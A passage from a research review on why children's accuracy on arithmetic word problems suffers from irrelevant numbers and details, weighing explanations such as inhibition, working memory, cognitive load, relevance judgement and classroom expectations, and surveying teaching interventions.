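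Larger studies of inhibition and mathematics suggest at most a modest connection. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibitory Control and Mathematical Ability in Elementary School Children*, pooled 241 effect sizes from 86 samples with 14,223 children and found an average correlation of 0.19, which means the two abilities share under 4% of their variance. The correlation was higher for resisting interference (0.21) than for stopping a response (0.14). A typical interference test shows a row of arrows and asks which way the middle one points, when the arrows around it may point the other way. The correlation did not differ significantly between the six areas of mathematics studied, but none of these consisted specifically of word problems, with or without distractors.

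Even a modest correlation may have little to do with inhibition itself. In *Visual distraction, inhibitory control, and children's math performance*, Lee, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) gave 321 third graders in Hong Kong arithmetic estimation tasks and tests of inhibition, both with visual distractors. The distractors significantly affected both, and response times on some of the tasks were correlated in the usual analysis. But such tests normally score inhibition as the difference between a condition with distractors and one without, and the researchers also examined which condition produced the correlation. They concluded that differences in inhibition did not explain performance in mathematics. The children who did well on both probably shared something more general, such as engagement with the task or skill at applying rules. The study used no word problems, and its lead researcher, Kerry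 Lee, had supervised Ng's thesis, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

### Does working memory matter more when there are distractors?

Children with better working memory solve more word problems. This alone doesn't support the working memory account of distractors, because word problems require working memory even when every word is relevant. The account makes the stronger prediction that working memory should matter more when distractors are present, which statisticians call an interaction.

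In *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs found that working memory predicted second graders' success on problems with and without irrelevant information, while nonverbal reasoning predicted it only on problems with irrelevant information. The added difficulty may therefore lie more in identifying what is relevant than in storing information, since a child has to work out how the quantities in a problem relate to one another to see that one of them is unconnected.

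Hickendorff measured working memory by having the Dutch pupils hear a series of words and click on them in reverse order. Scores on this test correlated about as strongly with success on problems containing an irrelevant number as with success on ordinary problems (0.455 and 0.452 for one-step problems, 0.456 and 0.470 for two-step problems). A formal test found no significant interaction between working memory and the presence of an irrelevant number (p = 0.49). However, the irrelevant numbers lowered these pupils' scores by only a few points, so there was little harm for working memory to prevent.

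That objection applies less to *Irrelevant information in geometry questions* (Nguyen, 2025), in which irrelevant information did significantly impair performance on geometry word problems. Working memory, reading comprehension and spatial ability all predicted scores, but none interacted with the presence of irrelevant information.

Interactions are hard to detect, so any one of these studies could have missed one. Their combined results are stronger evidence, because the studies covered different ages, tests and problems, and none found that a good working memory gives clear protection against distractors in particular.

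### Cognitive load theory

The best-known version of the working memory account is cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some lessons are harder to learn from than others. It distinguishes three kinds of load on working memory.

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the material itself, and is high when a learner must consider many connected elements at once.
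- **Extraneous load** comes from the way a lesson presents the material, such as a diagram whose labels are on another page.
- **Germane load** is the effort that goes into the learning itself.

All of these have to fit in working memory at once. An irrelevant detail adds extraneous load, which does no harm as long as the total stays within working memory's limit. Beyond that limit, less capacity is left for understanding. The theory therefore predicts that a distractor will do more harm in a harder problem.

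Hickendorff's results provide a rough check on whether limits of memory and attention explain the errors. An irrelevant number lowered scores about as much on one-step problems as on the harder two-step problems. The third graders solved so few two-step problems that their scores on them could not drop much further, but the older pupils, whose scores had more room to drop, showed no consistent difference between the two types of problem either.

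Researchers have tested the theory far more thoroughly with lessons than with word problems. Much of this work concerns seductive details, which are interesting but irrelevant information in teaching material. For example, a lesson on how lightning forms might include a story about a lightning strike that killed 16 people at a church in Rwanda. In a typical experiment, one group studies the lesson with such details, another studies it without them, and both then take the same test.

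*Keep it Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) pooled 58 studies with more than 7,500 students and found that those who learned with seductive details did worse. According to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning*, the harm was greater when the details appeared beside a relevant diagram or stayed on the screen throughout, and it was greater on paper than in digital formats. Most sessions lasted 6 to 12 minutes, far less than an ordinary class.

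A more recent meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026), put the average effect at g = −0.16, based on 177 effect sizes from 50 studies. The effect was largest for comprehension, followed by recall and then transfer (using what one has learned in a new situation). If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of −0.16 is a loss of about 3 points.

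The 2026 analysis also tested whether cognitive load is a mediator, meaning that the details impair learning by raising load. This kind of model estimates how much the details raise load and how much higher load is associated with lower scores, then multiplies the two. For example, if details raised load by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of load was associated with a loss of 0.3 in learning, the indirect effect would be −0.12. As cognitive load theory predicts, extraneous load was the main mediator, and intrinsic and germane load had no significant mediating effect.

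But these studies measure learning, which is a different task from solving a word problem. After a lesson, students have to remember and use material that is no longer in front of them, whereas they can reread a written word problem as often as they like. They can also put an irrelevant number straight into the calculation, which they can't do with a story about lightning. Seductive details are therefore more like literal distractors than numerical ones, though they are interesting by definition and an old oven is not. We can't conclude from the small effect in lessons that numerical distractors do little harm, or from evidence of overload in lessons that overload causes errors in arithmetic.

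### Load as a result of misjudged relevance

Even within lessons, the learning problems attributed to load may begin with a misjudgement of relevance. Experimenters randomly assign who sees the details, but not who experiences a high load, which they usually measure by asking learners how hard the material was to follow. A learner who can't tell what matters may try to fit every detail into the explanation, find this exhausting, and learn less. Load would then appear as a mediator in the statistical analysis.

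In *Are Seductive Details Seductive Only When You Think They Are Relevant?*, Eitel, Bender and Renkl (2018) tested this possibility by dividing 86 participants into three groups. One studied without seductive details, one studied with them, and one studied with them after being told they were irrelevant. Only the group that studied the details without a warning learned less than the group without details, and extraneous load mediated the harm. Both groups with details studied the same material, so the amount of material can't explain why only one of them learned less.

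*Seductive details do their damage also in longer learning sessions* (Bender, Renkl and Eitel, 2021) extended the test to longer periods of study. The details again harmed students who did not know that they were irrelevant. In the final phase, a drop in positive feelings mediated the harm, so in long lessons the details may do damage partly by worsening students' mood.

Practice also seems to help. *With task experience students learn to ignore the content* (2017) describes earlier experiments in which mismatched pictures at first hampered people learning new words, but stopped doing so once they had some experience with the task. Their working memory probably did not grow in that time, and it is more likely that they learned the pictures were useless. In *Testing the seductive details effect* (2021), students who read a longer seductive text did better on transfer than those who read a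 shorter one or none, which is even harder to explain by a simple limit on working memory.

A warning could also help learners in other ways, such as by letting them skip the details. Still, in these experiments the harm disappeared when researchers changed what people knew about relevance. In research on word problems, there is little evidence of this kind for the relevance account.

### Why correlations cannot settle the question

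Most of the evidence on word problems consists of correlations between abilities. Ng's results favor relevance identification over inhibition, but a test of one ability might, for several reasons, predict success better than a test of another even if both abilities matter equally.

One explanation is that the tests are similar. A child has to read and understand a word problem to sort its statements, just as to solve it, but not to press a key for the middle arrow. A test of relevance identification would therefore correlate with problem solving even if distractors did no harm.

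Another is measurement error, which weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A study may find no link with inhibition because it measured inhibition badly. A test's reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between children, and low reliability lowers the observed correlation. If the true correlation is 0.40 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. Inhibition scores are especially prone to low reliability because each is the difference between two averages, and both averages contain error. If a child takes 900 milliseconds to respond with distractors and 800 without, and each average is typically off by 40, the difference of 100 milliseconds is typically off by about 57.

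Passolunghi and colleagues chose poor solvers from the bottom 20% of scorers on a mathematics test and good solvers from between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Leaving out the children in between makes the contrast sharper than it would be in an ordinary class. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Children who solve many word problems get practice at judging relevance, so that skill may partly result from their success.

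On current evidence, the harm irrelevant numbers do to most pupils is best explained by difficulty identifying what is relevant. This explanation fits Ng's findings that literal distractors were harmless and that one irrelevant number did as much harm as three. It is also compatible with the finding that better working memory gave pupils no special protection. Poor inhibition remains a plausible explanation for children with attention difficulties, although that evidence comes from small samples. Working memory clearly matters for word problems in general. But difficulty identifying relevance is a less complete explanation than inhibition or working memory, because it does not explain why a child who knows what an oven is would think that its age affects the number of rolls.

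Experiments that change one factor at a time would be more decisive. Researchers could ask children to remember a list of words while they solve problems with and without distractors. If distractors hurt accuracy by filling working memory, they should hurt it more when children are also remembering the words. Researchers could also cross out the irrelevant sentence but leave it legible, which should help a child who can't judge relevance much more than one who can't suppress the number. A third option is to train inhibition. Zhu and colleagues cite two studies in which training improved children's inhibition but had minimal effects on their mathematics. However, a general mathematics score can't show whether such training makes children better at ignoring an irrelevant number.

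## Do students' habits and expectations explain their errors?

A child who knows that an oven's age has nothing to do with the number of rolls may still subtract it, because the child has learned at school that the numbers in a word problem are there for a reason. On this view, the child is applying a method that nearly always works to a problem where it fails. This explanation does not require weak inhibition or poor relevance identification.

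The learned behaviour could be a habit, in which case the child calculates without thinking about the bakery at all. It could also be an expectation, where the child notices that the 8 doesn't fit but uses it anyway because he or she assumes the teacher wants it used.

Textbooks give pupils good reason to develop these habits and expectations. According to the research review *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010), the typical problem in traditional textbooks, especially for the early grades, contains keywords that point to the operation, has one exact numerical answer, takes a couple of minutes at most and includes no irrelevant information. Pupils who have solved hundreds of these problems have rarely gained anything by asking whether a number was necessary.

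### Two routes to an answer

Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995) proposed in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems* that unsuccessful solvers use direct translation, in which they select numbers and keywords from the text and base their plan on those. They proposed that successful solvers first build a problem model and plan from that. Here are both approaches applied to the baker's problem, with the sentence "The oven is 8 years old" just before the question.

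| Stage | Direct translation | Problem model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Picks out 5, 12, 38 and 8, and the words "each", "sold" and "left" | Pictures trays of rolls, customers taking some away, and an 8-year-old oven |
| Planning | "Each" suggests multiplying, "sold" and "left" suggest subtracting | Rolls left are rolls baked minus rolls sold |
| Calculating | 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 38 = 22, 22 − 8 = 14 | 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 38 = 22 |
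| Answer | 14 | 22 |

A student who uses direct translation makes the error while reading. The student separates the 8 from the words "years old" and then treats it like any other number. The arithmetic that follows is correct. Without the sentence about the oven, both methods give 22, so a teacher who sees only the answers can't tell which method a student used and gives direct translation full marks.

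Hegarty and her colleagues compared the eye movements of successful and unsuccessful solvers, and *The Development of Strategies for Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (2023) counts this among several studies that support the theory. But they tested it with inconsistent wording, where a keyword suggests the wrong operation, not with surplus numbers. Extending the theory to surplus numbers is a natural inference, since someone who ignores the situation a problem describes has no way to see that a number is surplus.

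The two routes also leave out one way of getting 14. A pupil may build a good problem model, reach 22, notice the unused 8 and decide that something must be missing. That pupil's error comes from a belief about what word problems are like, not from the problem model.

### The age of the captain

The best-known evidence for such beliefs comes from the elementary-school team of the IREM in Grenoble, France, an institute for research on mathematics teaching. The team told 97 pupils in their second and third years of primary school, roughly 7 to 9 years old, that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) reports that 76 of them (78%) worked out an age from the two numbers.

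The team then wrote six more problems of this kind and gave them to 13 classes. After each problem, the pupils had to write what they thought of it.

| Response | Grades 2 and 3 (171 pupils) | Grades 4 and 5 (118 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without expressing doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Answered but expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said that nobody could answer | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
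| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Handed in a blank sheet | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |

Including those who expressed doubt, 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones calculated an answer from the numbers. This counts against the view that the habit simply grows with schooling. However, according to the review by Verschaffel and colleagues, Radatz found in 1983 that the share of children who tried to solve such problems rose between kindergarten and fourth grade. The habit may grow in the first years of school and then weaken, but the two studies used different children and problems, so confirming this would require a study that followed the same children.

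The pupils' remarks show that many of them did think about the content. One class of 28 pupils received two problems. In the first, 10 of 36 sheep fall off a boat, and the pupils again had to find the captain's age. In the second, a classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables, and they had to find the teacher's age. Nine pupils said they could not solve the first problem but gave the teacher's age as 28. One of them, Peter, found the second problem less stupid than the first. A teacher can easily be 28, and multiplying rows by tables is a familiar exercise, so the result looked right even though the method made no sense.

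Another child read that he had 10 red pencils in his pocket and was asked how old he was. He answered 20. When the adult pointed out that the boy knew he wasn't 20, the boy blamed the adult for not giving him the right numbers.

The Grenoble result became famous in France, where Stella Baruk wrote about it in a 1985 book, but later accounts have changed the figures. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) gives the 78% as a result for first and second graders. The original classes were CE1 and CE2, the second and third years of French primary school, so the "1" and "2" may have caused the mistake.

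In the United States, a popular version has 125 sheep, 5 dogs and a shepherd. Merseth (1993), in *How Old Is the Shepherd?*, wrote that three out of four schoolchildren give a numerical answer to it. She didn't give the number of children or their ages, and her only reference is a 1986 conference paper by Kurt Reusser. Her figure is therefore unusable as a measurement, though it is close to the Grenoble figures. Teacher-training slides also quote 84% for eighth graders and 75% for third graders, without sample sizes. The Colorado Department of Education recommends a 2013 video in which Kaplinsky reproduces the French result, but a video demonstration can't replace a documented sample.

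Merseth also quotes a child who tries 125 + 5 and 125 − 5, finds both too big, and settles happily on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. The passage closely resembles an interview with a fourth grader in Grenoble in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?*, but the French child started with division and tried the other operations only because the teacher brought them up. She also said she didn't know whether 25 was right. The American version leaves out the teacher's prompting and the child's doubt, which makes the child look more confident and more mechanical.

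The captain's problem may be limited evidence about distractors. It has no answer, so it tests whether pupils believe that every problem must have one. A pupil can solve the baker's problem without using the 8, and to go wrong there must also believe that a solution should use all the numbers. The two beliefs probably go together, but a child could easily hold one without the other.

### Suspension of sense-making and the didactical contract

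The American mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld called this behaviour "suspension of sense-making", meaning that pupils set aside what they know about the world while they do school mathematics. In a passage that Verschaffel and colleagues quote, he describes this as sensible, because it earns praise, avoids conflict and helps a child fit in.

Interviews support this interpretation. *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, by De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, quotes a 13-year-old in Northern Ireland who knew the everyday facts that made her answers unrealistic but "would never think to include them in a math problem". Other pupils told researchers that they had noticed the difficulty but calculated in the usual way because they had to produce some solution.

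A study by DeFranco and Curcio shows how much the setting can matter. Twenty sixth graders were asked how many 40-seat buses 328 people need. The division gives 8.2, so the answer is 9, but only two of the children gave a sensible response. Later the same children used a training telephone to order minivans for a class party, and 16 of the 20 ordered a sensible number or gave a good reason for their choice, so most of them evidently could interpret a remainder. The comparison is imperfect because the numbers also changed and the telephone task always came second, but those differences probably don't explain a rise from 2 to 16.

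Guy Brousseau, a French researcher on mathematics teaching, coined the term "didactical contract" for the unspoken expectations between teacher and pupils that lie behind such behaviour. The teacher sets problems that have answers and supplies the necessary data, and the pupil uses the data to produce an answer. The boy with the red pencils was in effect complaining that he had done his part but the adult had broken the contract by supplying the wrong numbers.

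De Corte and colleagues list the rules that pupils seem to follow: every problem makes sense and has exactly one correct answer, the text contains everything needed to find it, and you find it by calculating with the numbers given, "almost certainly with all of them". Pupils who followed that last rule would make an error on every problem that includes an irrelevant number.

A rule of using every number in a problem would also account for two findings by Ng. Irrelevant words without numbers did no harm, and the rule wouldn't apply to them. One irrelevant number did as much harm as three, and using even one would make a pupil's answer wrong. However, the rule doesn't explain why irrelevant words disturbed the inattentive children in Marzocchi and colleagues' study.

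De Corte and colleagues admit that the whole list of rules is basically hypothetical, with little direct evidence beyond anecdotes. There is better evidence that pupils who believe in such rules, and so expect to lose marks for thinking about the real situation, would often be right. In a Flemish study, 332 student teachers marked pupils' answers to seven problems that required real-world knowledge. They marked unrealistic answers as correct in 56% of cases and realistic ones in only 47%.

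### Using a surplus number as a reasonable inference

The philosopher Paul Grice offered a more general reason for assuming that every number matters. In his account of conversation, listeners assume that speakers are cooperating with them, and one maxim of cooperative speakers is to be relevant. Suppose a customer asks why the rolls are burnt and the baker answers, "The oven is 8 years old." The customer will assume that the oven's age caused the burning, even though the baker didn't say so, because otherwise the baker would have had no reason to mention it.

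A pupil can reason about a teacher in the same way. The teacher wrote the problem, knew the answer and chose to include the 8, so the 8 is probably needed. Whether this is a good inference depends on how often surplus numbers occur. Suppose a textbook contains 1,000 numbers, of which 980 are needed and 20 are surplus. A pupil who sees no use for 10% of the needed numbers and 90% of the surplus ones will find 98 needed numbers and 18 surplus ones pointless. A number that looks pointless to this pupil therefore has an 84% chance of being needed, so the pupil has good reason to distrust that impression.

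If 200 of the 1,000 numbers were surplus, the figure would fall to 31%. It would also fall to about 35% for a pupil in the original class who didn't see the need for just 1% of the needed numbers. Weaker pupils should therefore have more reason to use the rule. But Ng found that numerical distractors affected poor and average pupils about equally, though this may be because poor pupils had fewer correct answers to lose.

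Grice's maxim explains why a pupil might think that the 8 matters, but not why the pupil would subtract it from a number of rolls. To do that, the pupil also has to stop caring whether the calculation makes sense, or invent a story in which it does. Some German third graders invented such stories when an interviewer asked how they had got a shepherd's age by adding sheep and goats. They suggested that he had received an animal on every birthday, or had bought one each year to keep track of his age.

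The maxim also seems to apply differently to words and numbers. Pupils are used to decorative details such as a pizzeria or good friends and have no reason to expect them to affect the answer, but decorative numbers are much rarer. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) similarly treat mathematics as communication between people, in which logically extraneous information can affect what a reader infers. They extend this view to language models.

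### Mindless math in adults

Adults who left school long ago also do unnecessary arithmetic. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, asked 102 people how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box that is 3 feet deep, wide and long. 54% said 27, and only 26% gave the correct answer, 0.

In their first main study, 1,794 people in an online panel each answered one of three problems, with either easier or harder numbers. All three contain a numerical distractor in the sense used here. In the first, Joey buys only a pack of chips, but the text also gives the prices of water and gum. In the second, Billy has some pens and gives away pencils, and participants had to say how many pens he has left. In the third, they had to work out how many boxes a man needs for his toilet rolls, but the text also gives the number of boxes that fit in a crate.

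| Problem | Numbers | Correct | Needless calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $3.00, $1.00, $2.00 | 73% | 23% |
| Chips | $1.05, $0.75, $1.70 | 58% | 37% |
| Pens | 4 pens, 2 pencils | 90% | 10% |
| Pens | 28 pens, 9 pencils | 72% | 27% |
| Boxes | 10 rolls, 5 per box, 2 boxes per crate | 92% | 7% |
| Boxes | 288 rolls, 12 per box, 6 boxes per crate | 72% | 24% |

People did the needless calculation more often when it was harder, the opposite of what we would expect if laziness caused their errors. Answers based on that calculation made up 91% of all errors. The pattern appeared in seven of nine other problems the researchers tried, but in only three of those seven were the effects on both correct answers and needless calculations statistically significant.

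Lawson and colleagues tested the chips problem at four levels of difficulty. As the difficulty rose, the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 46%, then rose to 52% and 63%. The hardest version used prices of $3.13, $2.43 and $7.26. The researchers suggest that a very unpleasant sum may prompt people to reconsider what the question is.

One possible reason a moderately hard sum is more tempting than an easy one is that people have some attention to spare after an easy sum and use it to catch their mistake. The second study tested this with 602 people. Those with easier numbers gave the correct answer more often (37% against 17%), but not because they caught more mistakes. In both groups, 13% said they had added numbers and then not used the sum. But 34% of those with easier numbers said they had never added anything, compared with 18% of those with harder ones. If these reports are accurate,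 the difficulty of the sum seems to affect how people initially understand the problem.

In separate ratings, people expected the harder sums to take more effort and thought that doing them would be more impressive. Effort might explain the errors because planning the sum draws attention away from the question, which is close to an attention account. The errors might instead come from the wish to impress, which would be a social cause, as in a classroom. Both ratings rose almost together as the sums got harder, so these data can't separate the two explanations.

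The second study is also relevant to Grice's explanation. Participants picked the three prices from menus before they saw the problem, so they had less reason to think the researchers had chosen those numbers for a purpose. Most still added all three, 53% with easier numbers and 68% with harder ones. This counts against the idea that people read a purpose into particular numbers. It doesn't rule out Grice's explanation, because the researchers had still written the sentences about water and gum. Choosing the three prices might even make people feel more strongly that all three are needed.

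### How to tell expectations from limits of attention

Interviewing pupils after a mistake can suggest why they made it. A pupil who says that the oven's age doesn't matter, but that he thought he had to use it, was following an expectation. One who is surprised to see the 8 in his calculation probably used it out of habit or failed to suppress it. But pupils can make up reasons afterwards, and Verschaffel and colleagues regard it as extremely difficult to tell these from the reasons pupils had at the time. The children who explained the shepherd's age by his birthday presents may have thought of the presents only when the interviewer asked.

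Researchers could instead change where the numbers come from. They could give pupils the same baker's problem either as an exercise written by their teacher or as notes the baker made for other purposes. The text would be the same, so limited attention should cause about as many errors in both cases. If pupils use the oven's age because they think the teacher meant it to matter, they should use it less often when it comes from the notes.

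Warnings are easier to arrange. A general warning that some numbers are not needed tells pupils that they don't have to use them all, but leaves them to work out which ones to ignore. It should therefore help pupils who use every number against their own judgement, and do much less for pupils who can't identify what is relevant. Telling pupils which number they don't need should help both groups, but neither warning should do much for pupils with weak inhibition.

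Any warning may also make pupils slow down and reread the problem, which would help regardless of what causes their errors. To control for this, researchers could give another group an equally stern warning about something else, such as careless arithmetic.

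## Which kinds of teaching help students ignore extraneous information?

Teaching can raise scores on problems with distractors without helping pupils ignore them, because pupils who learn to calculate more reliably will solve more problems of every kind. To find out whether a method weakens the effect of distractors, researchers have to test pupils on problems with and without distractors and see whether the method reduces the drop in accuracy. These invented figures show the difference.

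| | Clean problems | With distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| After general teaching | 79% | 67% | 12 points |
| After teaching aimed at distractors | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

The general teaching helps the class more, even on problems with distractors, and a teacher might well prefer it. But a distractor still lowers these pupils' performance as much as before.

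Teaching pupils how to solve word problems can realistically raise their scores on word problems in general by 19 points, if the standard deviation is 20. Vessonen, Hellstrand and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of mathematical word problem-solving interventions among elementary schoolers*, pooled 115 reports on 20,456 pupils in grades 1 to 6 and found an average effect of 0.95 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Myers, Witzel and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Mathematics Word-Problem Solving Interventions for Elementary Students*, pooled 52 studies of pupils with mathematics difficulties and found an average effect of 1.01, or 0.81 without outliers.

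Neither average shows whether teaching reduced the accuracy drop caused by extraneous information. Both teams found that results depended on factors including the amount of teaching and the type of test, but neither lists distractors in the test problems as one of those factors. Vessonen notes that studies with weaker methods reported larger gains, so the averages may also be too high. She recommends explicitly teaching pupils how to solve problems with demanding features, including unnecessary information. That is a sensible inference from how hard such problems are, but it isn't based on comparing lessons with and without them.

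### Cues and warnings

The quickest method is to tell students to expect distractors. Muth tested cues of this kind with middle-school students in a 1991 experiment. Eitel, Bender and Renkl found that pointing out the irrelevant details in a lesson can be enough to stop them from doing harm.

A general warning could also cause errors, however, because a pupil who expects surplus numbers may leave out a number that matters. Suppose a warning prevents errors on 8 of every 100 problems with distractors but causes errors on 3 of every 100 problems without them. It will then raise the total score only if more than 27% of the problems on the test contain distractors, and the share in most textbooks is far lower. An experiment on warnings therefore needs to include problems without distractors to detect the errors that warnings cause.

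A warning about extraneous information may teach pupils little, even if it works perfectly on a test. It prompts them to look for irrelevant details when they otherwise wouldn't, but their homework the next day won't include the warning. For lasting improvement, pupils have to learn to ask which information is relevant without being prompted, and to answer correctly.

### Teaching pupils to judge relevance

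Low and Over's sorting task tests exactly this judgement. Here are its three kinds of problem, based on the baker's.

| Information in the problem | Correct judgement |
|---|---|
| 5 trays, 12 rolls on each, 38 rolls sold | Sufficient |
| 5 trays, 38 rolls sold | Missing |
| 5 trays, 12 rolls on each, 38 rolls sold, an oven 8 years old | Irrelevant information included |

The task is also suitable for training, because a teacher can correct each judgement before any calculation starts. Low, Over and colleagues used it for this purpose in 1994. Mixing the three kinds of problem also helps, because pupils can't judge them all correctly by assuming that every number is necessary or that there is always something to discard. They have to think about what each question requires.

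*Effects of Intervention on Word-Problem Language Features of Grade 3 Students* (Powell, Stevens and Berry, 2019) provides direct evidence that younger children can learn to spot irrelevant information. The study tested two versions of a word-problem programme with 145 third graders who had difficulty with mathematics. The children solved problems and answered questions about the language in them. Those in the programmes improved more than children in ordinary lessons at identifying irrelevant information and at labelling their answers (e.g. writing "22 rolls" instead of "22"). They did no better at naming a broader category, such as "baked goods" for rolls and cakes.

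Better answers to questions about relevance are encouraging because Ng found that children who could identify relevant information also solved more problems. But this was a correlation, and a child may learn to say that the oven's age is irrelevant when an adult asks, yet still use that number when nobody asks. Better answers are therefore not enough to show that extraneous information lowers students' accuracy less than before.

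H. Lee Swanson and his colleagues tried to connect judging what is relevant with solving the problem by having children put problems into their own words. In *The Effect of Explicit and Direct Generative Strategy Training and Working Memory* (Swanson, Moran and colleagues, 2014), third graders had 20 half-hour lessons over ten weeks. A tutor first read a problem aloud and asked the children what the question was, which information they needed and which they didn't. For another problem, the children then wrote down all three in their own words, compared what they had written, and solved the problem. Finally, they worked on three problems alone. Problems in the first five lessons had no irrelevant sentences, and by the last five lessons each problem had four.

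The comparison group spent the same amount of time in small groups with the class teacher, so extra attention can't easily explain a difference. Swanson, Moran and colleagues had used much the same method in *Generative Strategies, Working Memory, and Word Problem Solving Accuracy in Children* (2013), but their comparison children did only a short warm-up of number exercises before returning to ordinary work.

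The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, has examined both trials. On every word-problem measure it lists, children with mathematics difficulties who had been trained to restate everything had higher average scores than similar children in the comparison groups. The averages were 0.80 against 0.27 and 1.10 against 0.72 in the 2014 trial, and 0.83 against 0.48 in the 2013 trial. None of the differences was statistically significant.

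These results are weak evidence either way, because the comparisons involved only 45 and 33 children and could easily have missed a useful effect. If the training had a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two equal groups would give a significant result about 37% of the time with 45 children and 28% of the time with 33. Adjusting for earlier scores, as such trials usually do, improves the odds somewhat.

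An older method had students edit the problem itself. *The Effects of Specialized Skill Instruction on the Ability of Sixth-Grade Students* (Kuzminski, 1984) describes how Cohen and Stover asked 35 gifted sixth and eighth graders to rewrite 15 word problems. From the students' changes, Cohen and Stover identified three obstacles: the lack of a diagram, extraneous information, and numbers in the wrong order. Pupils who learned to add diagrams then solved more problems. Because this result concerns the missing diagram, it isn't evidence that students learned to deal with extraneous information.

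Kuzminski's own trial combined many such skills. Sixth graders in four schools worked through six weekly packets on reading, vocabulary, graphics and problem solving, while four other schools served as the comparison. Of the 578 pupils, those with average mathematics scores and average or high reading scores benefited. Pupils who were weak in either subject or already very good at computation did not. The strongest pupils may have had little left to gain. The lack of benefit for weak pupils is more worrying, and it recurs in Swanson's later work.

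### Crossing out sentences and practising with more of them

In other trials, Swanson's tutors taught a fixed series of steps. *Cognitive strategy interventions improve word problem solving and working memory in children* (Swanson, 2015) describes the fullest of these trials, with 204 third graders in southern California. Here are the steps applied to a shorter version of the baker's problem: "The baker made 60 rolls. The oven is 8 years old. By noon the baker had sold 38 rolls. How many rolls are left?"

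1. Find the question and underline it: "How many rolls are left?"
2. Circle the numbers: 60, 8 and 38.
3. Put a square around the key word: "left".
4. Cross out the information you don't need: "The oven is 8 years old."
5. Decide whether to add, subtract or do both: subtract.
6. Solve the problem: 60 − 38 = 22.

Steps 2 and 3 come close to direct translation, the habit of working from numbers and keywords, so ignoring surplus information depends on step 4. Step 4 is a reminder to look for such information, but it doesn't explain how to recognize it. A child who believes that the age matters will leave the sentence in, follow the other steps correctly, and get the wrong answer.

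One group of children learned these verbal steps. Another learned to put the numbers into diagrams, a third learned both, and a fourth received only normal school lessons. The trained children had 20 half-hour lessons in groups of four or five. The problems they solved alone contained one irrelevant sentence in the first seven lessons and five out of eight in the last three.

After the lessons, the children took a standard test of story problems. Their scores were adjusted for earlier scores and reading ability, and are given here in standard deviations of the scores before training. Children taught the verbal steps had the highest average, 0.54, compared with 0.36 for those taught only diagrams, 0.32 for those taught both methods, and 0.32 for those who had only normal lessons.

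### Why working memory changed the results

The averages conceal large differences between children. Swanson divided them by whether they had mathematics difficulties, defined by low scores on word problems, and by whether their working memory was in the upper or lower half of the sample. The figures below are the effects of each method compared with normal lessons. (The paper's explanation of the signs is the wrong way round, but its adjusted averages show that positive values favour the training.)

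| Children | Verbal steps | Diagrams | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulties, lower working memory | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Difficulties, higher working memory | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| No difficulties, lower working memory | −0.11 | −0.53 | −1.00 |
| No difficulties, higher working memory | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Swanson had considered that strategies might compensate for a small working memory by giving children a way to organize the problem, or might use up working memory themselves and so help only children who had some to spare. The results fit the second possibility better. Remembering six steps, with or without two kinds of diagram, itself takes working memory.

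The training did little for most of the children it was meant to help, because about two thirds of the children with difficulties were in the lower half for working memory. Children without difficulties but with lower working memory did worse with both methods together than with no training. Swanson suggests that the ordinary curriculum may have suited these children particularly well, and those who received no training did improve a lot.

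However, the individual figures are very uncertain. With 204 children of four kinds split among four groups, each combination has about 13 children on average, and only about eight for children with difficulties and higher working memory. Swanson also compared the methods on two tests of working memory and found one effect of 3.89. An effect that large from so few children is more likely to reflect chance differences between the groups than a large change in their memory. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure, but it also needs to be tested in a larger trial.

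The advantage of the verbal steps over the combination is also uncertain. Swanson (2014), in *Does Cognitive Strategy Training on Word Problems Compensate for Working Memory Capacity*, tested both methods with third graders in another trial. Among 29 children with difficulties, those who learned only the verbal steps averaged 0.99 on the story-problem test, and those who also learned diagrams averaged 0.26, but the difference was not statistically significant. The combination did not significantly outperform ordinary lessons either, which averaged 0.16.

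### Did the strategies help, or the practice?

All the trained children in the 2015 trial practised on problems with irrelevant sentences, whichever strategy they learned. Swanson acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this practice from the effect of the strategies.

In *The Effects of Mathematics Strategy Instruction for Children with Serious Problem-Solving Difficulties*, Swanson, Orosco and Lussier (2014) divided 193 third graders into five groups. One group used the same kind of booklets, with a growing number of irrelevant sentences, but learned no explicit strategies. Among children with difficulties, this practice raised scores on problems the researchers had written, compared with no extra lessons. On standardized tests, it was the combination of verbal steps and diagrams that raised scores.

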